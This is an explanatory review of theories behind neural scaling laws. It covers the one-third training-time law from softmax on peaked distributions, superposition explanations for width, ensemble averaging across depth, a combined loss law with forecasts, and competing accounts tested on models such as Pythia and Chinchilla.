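*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* isolates the softmax function, which has no special role in either of these theories. It uses a teacher-student setup, in which one network, the student, is trained to match the outputs of a fixed network, the teacher. Both networks have a single layer that multiplies a random input of 32 numbers by a matrix to get 128 scores, then applies softmax to turn them into probabilities. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, so its minimum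 is zero.

The main setting is $\beta^*$, the spread of the teacher's scores, which Liu and colleagues varied from about 0.6 to 600. A large spread gives peaked distributions. The student's loss fell quickly, almost exponentially, when the spread was small, but it fell as a power law when the spread was large, even though the data contained no power law.

To explain this, they assume that the student's matrix soon points in the same direction as the teacher's and afterwards only grows. Its state is then a single number, the spread of its own scores, $\beta$. An expansion borrowed from the physics of low temperatures gives the loss. Its leading terms combine into

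$$L \approx \frac{c}{\beta}\left(1 - \frac{\beta}{\beta^*}\right)^2$$

where $c$ is a constant. While $\beta$ is far below $\beta^*$, the bracket is close to 1. The loss is then proportional to $1/\beta$, and its gradient to $1/\beta^2$. Small training steps increase $\beta$ in proportion to the gradient, and the rest is integration:

$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \beta^3 \propto \tau \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \beta \propto \tau^{1/3}, \quad L \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

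To halve the loss, the student must double its scores, which takes eight times as long. Training slows because the gradient shrinks faster than the loss.

Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), three physicists at Leipzig University, took up this result and the questions it left open. Their paper, *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, gives a more visual explanation of the $1/\beta$. If the teacher is certain of every answer, the student's loss on an input depends on the gap between its two highest scores. At $\beta = 10$, an input whose gap is 1 in units of $\beta$ has a loss of only 0.00005, while one whose gap is 0.1 has a loss of 0.31. Nearly all the loss comes from near-ties with gaps of about $1/\beta$ or less, and the share of such inputs is proportional to $1/\beta$.

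The target must therefore be peaked, and the student must be at an intermediate stage, with $\beta$ well above about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for $n$ possible outputs (3.1 for 128) but well below $\beta^*$. Near $\beta^*$, the bracket in the formula dominates and the loss falls much faster. Numerical checks at $\beta^* = 100$ gave exponents of 1.15 for the loss and 2.26 for the gradient instead of 1 and 2. These errors nearly cancel in the time exponent, which is 0.35 instead of 1/3.

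In actual training with Adam at the best learning rate, the loss followed the one-third law and $\beta$ grew with an exponent of 0.38. The law also held for data with a power-law structure, for networks with more layers, and for a different network trained to recognise handwritten digits.

One experiment did not fit the explanation. With weight decay, $\beta$ almost stopped growing, yet the loss still fell with an exponent of one third. The student must have been improving by rotating its weights towards the teacher's. The derivation assumes that this rotation has already happened. Liu and colleagues suggest that gradients may vanish in the same way in every direction, but they admit that their theory cannot explain this case. This matters because developers commonly train language models with weight decay.

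### Noise, optimizers and attention

Kühn and colleagues fill in part of what was missing with a calculation that includes both the noise from random batches and the rotation of the student. They also calculate the rate of mistakes, meaning how often the student's top choice differs from the teacher's. A perfectly aligned student makes no mistakes, since scaling up all the scores does not change which is highest. In their calculation, noise keeps the student slightly misaligned, and at a fixed learning rate the rate of mistakes also falls with an exponent of one third. If the learning rate decays as one over the square root of time, the exponent for mistakes rises to 0.42 while that for the loss drops to 0.17. However, their student has no weight decay and its scores grow without limit, so the case in which growth stops remains unexplained.

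Both derivations assume that training follows the gradient, as SGD does on average. Lee and colleagues compared SGD with Adam and five other optimizers on the same kind of one-layer network. They split the loss into two parts, one due to the student's scores being too small and the other due to its misalignment. These parts fell with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33 under SGD, but 0.48 and 0.08 under Adam, so no single power law described Adam's whole loss curve. This conflicts with the earlier paper's assumption that Adam behaves like SGD apart from a constant factor.

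The one-third law still holds in a different form. A higher learning rate makes the scores grow faster but increases misalignment, so Lee and colleagues looked for the learning rate that best balanced the two at each amount of data. The lowest loss they could reach fell as the amount of data to the power −0.341 for both SGD and Adam. Their theory attributes this to a trade-off in which twice the first exponent plus the second is always about 1. The theory is less accurate about the best learning rate itself. For Adam, its idealised form predicts that this rate falls as the amount of data to the power −0.17, but the measured exponent was −0.25.

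Besides the softmax at its output, a language model has several in each layer, one per attention head, that set how much the head draws from each earlier token. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) built a toy model with two softmax functions, one that selects among eight internal transformations and one that produces the output. The loss followed the one-third law whenever at least one of them had to learn a peaked distribution. They also proved that, for an aligned student, almost any sensible measure of error falls as $1/\beta$. Based on measurements of language models, they argue that the bottleneck is more likely to be in attention than in the output layer, where the earlier paper had placed it.

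The exponent is independent of many details of the data, but the proof requires near-ties to be reasonably common, meaning that the density of gaps does not drop to zero as the gap shrinks. The same calculation would give a time exponent of one half if the density fell to zero in proportion to the gap, and 1 if every input had a clear winner by some fixed margin.

### Do skill frequencies set the exponent?

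Chen and colleagues obtained both answers in one experiment. Their student learns to reproduce 1,024 features whose frequencies fall as $1/i^{\alpha}$. When it has a dimension for each feature, it learns the common ones first, and if all features are equally important, the loss falls with an exponent of $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$. When it has fewer dimensions and represents the features as random overlapping directions, it learns them all in parallel, and the exponent is close to 1 for every frequency curve tried. The researchers do not know why. The reported tenfold acceleration refers to the exponents, which are 0.09 and 1 at $\alpha = 1.1$, rather than training times. It applies only to the middle of training, since the narrower student eventually stops improving.

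The accounts make different predictions for how the loss falls with training time:

| Account | Exponent | At $\alpha = 1.5$ | At $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model; Chen and colleagues without superposition | $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Domino model | $\alpha-1$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Chen and colleagues with superposition | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax theory | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

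An exponent of one third measured on a single dataset cannot distinguish the softmax theory from the quantization model, which gives the same value at $\alpha = 1.5$. Distinguishing them requires varying the skill frequencies. *Physics of Skill Learning* does this with small networks learning 500 parity tasks. The exponent rose with $\alpha$, and for the best settings of Adam it lay between the quantization and Domino predictions. The result does not refute the softmax theory, because these networks did not have to reproduce a peaked distribution over many outputs, but it shows that skill frequencies can set the exponent in a real network.

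Several of these processes could operate in the same model. If the loss is a sum of power laws, the one with the smallest exponent eventually dominates. Superposition with an exponent of 1 is then compatible with the softmax theory, because that part of the loss falls faster than the one-third law. Skill frequencies are a bigger problem, because for $\alpha$ close to 1, as with tokens, both frequency-based formulas give exponents near zero, and a term that falls so slowly would eventually hide the one-third law. The softmax theory therefore needs an explanation for why rare skills do not slow training. The parallel learning that Chen and colleagues observed could provide one, but their network has no softmax, so their experiments do not show whether the two effects combine in this way.

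## Measurements on real language models and what they imply for forecasting

Liu and several co-authors have looked for all three mechanisms (overlap for width, averaging for depth, softmax for training time) in language models with public parameters and in DeepMind's Chinchilla results. The evidence is strongest for training time and weakest for depth.

### Width: overlaps in the output matrix

A language model scores possible next tokens by multiplying its final internal vector by an output matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. In the superposition paper, Liu and colleagues treated these rows as counterparts to the feature directions in their toy model. They measured the overlap between every pair of rows in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No row had zero length, so the models represent every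 token. Since the vocabularies are many times larger than the models' widths, $m$, this is strong superposition. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, though the points were too noisy for them to fit a line.

This test is easy to pass because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$, so an untrained matrix would give the same result. Rows can't do much better than random, since the Welch bound, a lower limit on the mean squared overlap, is 98% of $1/m$ for 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000. The measurement does rule out rows that overlap much more than random ones.

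The step from tokens to features is harder to defend, and Liu and colleagues call it a "naive mapping". Every token has a row in the output matrix by design, and a token whose row had zero length would get the same score in every context. A language model is therefore largely forced to represent its tokens, but it is much less constrained in which concepts its middle layers represent. Interpretability researchers mostly look for these concepts, and the output matrix does not show how they overlap.

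Liu and colleagues also measured the models' losses on four collections of text. They fitted a power of width plus a separate constant for each combination of model family and collection, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from the exponent for model size. Neither number isolates width, because the wider models are also deeper. Chinchilla's depth $\ell$ grows more slowly than its width $m$, roughly as $m^{0.67}$. If depth adds an error that falls as $1/\ell$, the total should fall a little more slowly than $1/m$, so exponents slightly below 1 are compatible with the theory.

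### Time: losses at saved checkpoints

The developers of Pythia published copies of each model saved at many points during training. For *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu and colleagues measured the loss of these copies on web text. They left out the earliest copies and fitted each model's loss with a power of dynamic time plus a constant. They report exponents of 0.31 to 0.37 for four Pythia models between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Three OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, also gave exponents near one third.

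After each model's constant was subtracted, the Pythia curves lay almost on top of one another, so the coefficient hardly depends on model size. A single straight line on logarithmic axes explained 98% of the variation when the curves were plotted against dynamic time, compared with 93% when they were plotted against the number of steps. The theory predicts this result, which could easily have turned out otherwise.

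Next-token distributions in language also seem peaked enough for the theory to apply. Random scores over 32,000 tokens would need a spread of about 6.9 to make the next token as predictable as Chinchilla's irreducible loss implies, which is above the theory's threshold of about 4.6 for that vocabulary. The mechanism fits less well late in training. The spread of Pythia's scores grew with an exponent near one third at first and then stopped growing, but the loss kept falling at the same rate. The toy network with weight decay behaved the same way, and the derivation does not explain that case.

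### Depth: three ways to use many layers

Each Transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. In the depth paper, Liu and colleagues compare three ways a stack of layers could divide the computation.

- **Compositional assembly:** each layer builds on the one before to reach a higher level of abstraction, for example from grammar to meaning.
- **Procedural assembly:** the layers are small steps along a smooth path, like short straight lines that approximate a curve.
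- **Ensemble averaging:** many layers attempt the same correction, and their partly independent errors cancel when added.

They measured the angle by which each layer turns the internal vector, using about two million tokens of web text. In a 24-layer Pythia model, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees and each middle layer by roughly 26. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. For the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, the vector stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers made smaller turns, roughly in proportion to $1/\ell$. Extra layers thus divide the same work more finely, whereas under compositional assembly they would add new stages. Successive updates pointed in only weakly related directions, which suggests the vector's path through the layers is not smooth. Qwen2.5 and OPT models behaved similarly, although the last few layers in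 OPT seemed to do something different.

To see how loss depends on depth, the team fitted separate power laws for width, depth and data to 203 of the 245 reconstructed Chinchilla results, leaving out those with the highest losses. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when the first and last layers were not counted.

If layers reduce error by averaging, each of $\ell$ layers contributes an independent error of size $1/\ell$. These errors add up like the steps of a random walk, to about $\sqrt{\ell}\times 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Loss grows as the square of the error, so it falls as $1/\ell$, an exponent of 1. If the layers instead follow a smooth path, a straight step of length $1/\ell$ misses the curve by about $1/\ell^2$. Added the same way, these errors total about $1/\ell^{3/2}$, and the loss falls as $1/\ell^3$.

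The researchers checked both predictions in a teacher-student setup with a 128-layer teacher and students of 6 to 48 layers. A teacher with the same weights in every layer follows a smooth path, and one with independent weights follows a jagged path. The exponent stayed near 1 with the jagged teacher but rose to about 3 by the end of training with the smooth teacher. A student design that takes more accurate steps raised the exponent for smooth paths to about 4 and left the exponent for jagged paths near 1.

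An exponent near 1 in a language model is not enough to distinguish averaging from a smooth path that the model has only partly learned. Early in training, the smooth teacher also gave an exponent near 1, and when its outputs were peaked, training was too slow to finish within the computing budget. Language models learn peaked outputs, and their loss is usually still falling when training stops. The weakly related updates favour averaging, but even the students of smooth teachers had updates that were far from aligned. Liu and colleagues accept that they cannot exclude other mechanisms. Trying the more accurate step design in a real language model would be a better test, because it should improve the exponent only if the path is smooth.

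### Looking for a function in one layer

Layers can still do different things without compositional assembly. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form groups, with averaging inside each group, and they illustrate this with causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Adding noise to the vectors for the landmark's name made the model fail. They then restored one original vector at a time, at a single layer and word, and recorded how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

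Restoring a vector at the landmark's name brought the answer back in one group of layers, and restoring one at "downtown" did so in a later group. Many layers within each group worked, but recovery varied irregularly from one layer to the next. The team interprets this as a sign of redundant, noisy computation.

If this is right, researchers can't conclude that a function is located in one layer because they see a strong effect there, or that a layer plays no part because removing it has a weak effect. To edit a fact or monitor a behaviour, they would have to consider the whole group. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that edits spread over several layers work better than edits to one.

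The example is weak evidence because it is a single prompt, and the five smaller Pythia models the team tried gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without noise. Layers also pass their vectors on, so restoring a vector after the decisive layer should work even if only that layer did the computation. Only the irregular variation suggests redundancy.

### One law for width, depth and training time

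Liu and Gore add the three terms together:

$$L - L_0 = \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}}$$

They expect this to hold for large, well-trained models, where effects that mix the terms should be small. If a model reads each text only once and the learning rate and batch size stay the same across runs, dynamic time is proportional to the number of training tokens $D$, so the last term becomes $c_D/D^{1/3}$.

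The law for model size follows from choosing the best shape. Since $N \approx 12m^2\ell$, making a model 1% wider costs as many parameters as making it 2% deeper. At the best shape both changes must reduce the loss equally, so the width term has to be twice the depth term:

$$\frac{c_m}{m} = \frac{2c_\ell}{\ell} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{m}{\ell} = \frac{c_m}{2c_\ell}$$

Width and depth therefore both grow as $N^{1/3}$, and the two terms combine into $c_N/N^{1/3}$. The exponent of 1/3 is close to Chinchilla's measured value of 0.34.

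With equal exponents, the best split of a fixed compute budget $C \approx 6ND$ makes the size and data terms equal, so $N$ and $D$ both grow as $C^{1/2}$. The reducible loss then falls as $C^{-1/6}$.

Halving it takes $2^6 = 64$ times the compute, spent on 8 times the parameters and 8 times the tokens. The eightfold increase in parameters comes from doubling both width and depth. With the coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to Chinchilla, the numbers for one model are:

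| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Depth | 32 | 64 |
| Parameters | 1.6 billion | 12.9 billion |
| Training tokens | 59 billion | 468 billion |
| Loss from limited training | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Loss from limited width | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Loss from limited depth | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Reducible loss | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Because the irreducible loss of about 1.79 does not change, the total falls by only 12%, from 2.34 to 2.06.

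Liu and Gore's main fits fix the exponents in advance and adjust only the coefficients, which shows that the law is compatible with the data but not that other exponents would fit worse. They also report fits with free exponents, which gave 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for data on Chinchilla. On Farseer, a more recent set of models, they gave 0.30 ± 0.01 for size and 0.349 ± 0.009 for data. Liu and Gore call these results broadly consistent with the theory, which is fair, but the width exponent is two standard errors below the predicted 1, and Farseer's size exponent is three below the predicted one third. The effect of such differences grows with extrapolation. With a thousand times the parameters, the size term shrinks tenfold if the exponent is one third and eightfold if it is 0.30.

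The stated errors are also too small because they omit the uncertainty from choosing which results to exclude. The depth paper's fit to the same Chinchilla data, with a different cut-off, gave 0.98 for width and 0.30 for data. Separating width from depth is especially hard because developers usually increase both together. In Farseer the two are exactly proportional, so no fit can separate their terms. Loss also depends only weakly on the ratio of width to depth. Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio between about 20 and 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss.

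### Three forecasts

The first forecast is that the exponents will stay fixed while the coefficients can improve. Changes to the data, the architecture or the optimizer would shift the loss curve without making it steeper. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a newer optimizer that appears to speed up training by a constant factor compared with Adam. They expect the same of designs such as mixture of experts, in which each token uses only part of the network. Because the exponent is so small, lowering the compute coefficient by 10% has the same effect as using 1.9 times the compute. A forecast based on compute alone could therefore be far off even if the exponent is right.

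Second, Liu and Gore argue that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, may be limited more by the number of training steps than by the supply of unique text. In their theory, progress slows because gradients shrink. More passes over the same text could supply the extra steps if the text is varied and good enough. They did not test this with repeated data. Their argument also assumes that every batch is new, but once a model has partly memorised its training text, its gradients are a poorer guide to unseen text.

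The third forecast, from the superposition paper, is that the benefit of width will follow a power law at least until the width approaches the vocabulary size. At that point every token could have its own direction and the interference could vanish. Many recent models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, far more than their widths, so models could become much wider before reaching that point. But the forecast depends on treating tokens as features. If models represent many more concepts than tokens, as Liu and colleagues think possible, the power law could continue for longer.

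### Rival accounts of the exponents

The most direct challenge comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict the data exponent from two properties of a text collection. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, as $n^{-\beta}$, and the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$ when a model can use $n$ earlier tokens. Estimates from $D$ tokens contain noise of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. A model can therefore learn only from correlations stronger than this, which limits its useful context to

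$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The reducible loss then falls as $D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. Measuring $\beta$ and $\gamma$ gave predicted exponents of 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss curves of small Transformers trained on these collections agreed well with the predictions, which used no parameters fitted to those curves. At these exponents, halving the data term takes about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and 136 times as much for WikiText, compared with 8 times under the one-third law.

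Liu and Gore reply that the two theories may describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are still flat and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and softmax determines the exponent. This fits the early part of real training curves. But if the two terms add, the one that decays more slowly should dominate late in training, which is the same difficulty that skill frequencies raise. That term would have to fade once predictions become peaked, and Liu and Gore do not show why it should.

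Part of the disagreement may come from the fitting. Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the whole loss as though it fell towards zero, and leaving out a floor makes exponents look smaller. They also tested useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and say it remains open whether the theory holds at industrial scale. Training on repeated text could help settle the disagreement, because their theory predicts that extra passes over the same text cannot reduce the sampling noise that hides distant correlations, whereas Liu and Gore expect extra training steps to keep helping.

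*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) partly supports Liu's position but also challenges it. They trained two-layer Transformers on random walks over a network of about 8,000 points. This data had no power laws in it, yet the loss still followed power laws in model size and the amount of data. But the exponents depended on the kind of data. When they replaced text generated from word-pair frequencies with text from small language models, the exponent for model size fell from 0.98 to about 0.5. On real web text it was about 0.35 with the standard way of setting initial weights and learning rates, and 0.5 with another.

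These networks do not test the one-third size law directly because their depth was fixed. At fixed depth, parameters grow no faster than the square of width, so the combined law predicts a size exponent of at least one half. The result of 0.5 on web text fits this prediction, but the result of 0.35 does not. A change in the training setup could move the exponent this far, which is a problem for the idea that exponents are fixed. However, two-layer networks with contexts of 50 to 100 tokens may be too small for the law to apply.

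Barkeshli and colleagues also refitted the Chinchilla data, allowing a different data exponent for each model size. Most of these exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6, and the fit was much closer than with the additive formula, as one would expect with so many more parameters. A neural-network fit predicted held-out results with about half the squared error of the additive formula. The combined law has the same additive form, so it may not be the best choice for precise forecasts. The neural-network fit nevertheless gave a compute exponent of 0.16, close to one sixth.

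Blake Bordelon, Mary Letey and Cengiz Pehlevan proposed another alternative in 2025, a theory of regression in linear models. Liu and Gore write that the exponents in this line of work depend on both power laws in the data and architectural features, such as the number of linear layers, but object that nobody has firmly connected such models to the training of real language models. Pehlevan also co-wrote the one-third time paper.

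### From loss to capability

All these measurements come from dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters, and most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. It is still only a prediction that mixture-of-experts models have the same exponents. The law also covers only pre-training loss, and developers then train their models further, for example with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues note that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in how well they reason or respond to such training. The evaluator METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person, and the combined law does not predict how fast that length grows.
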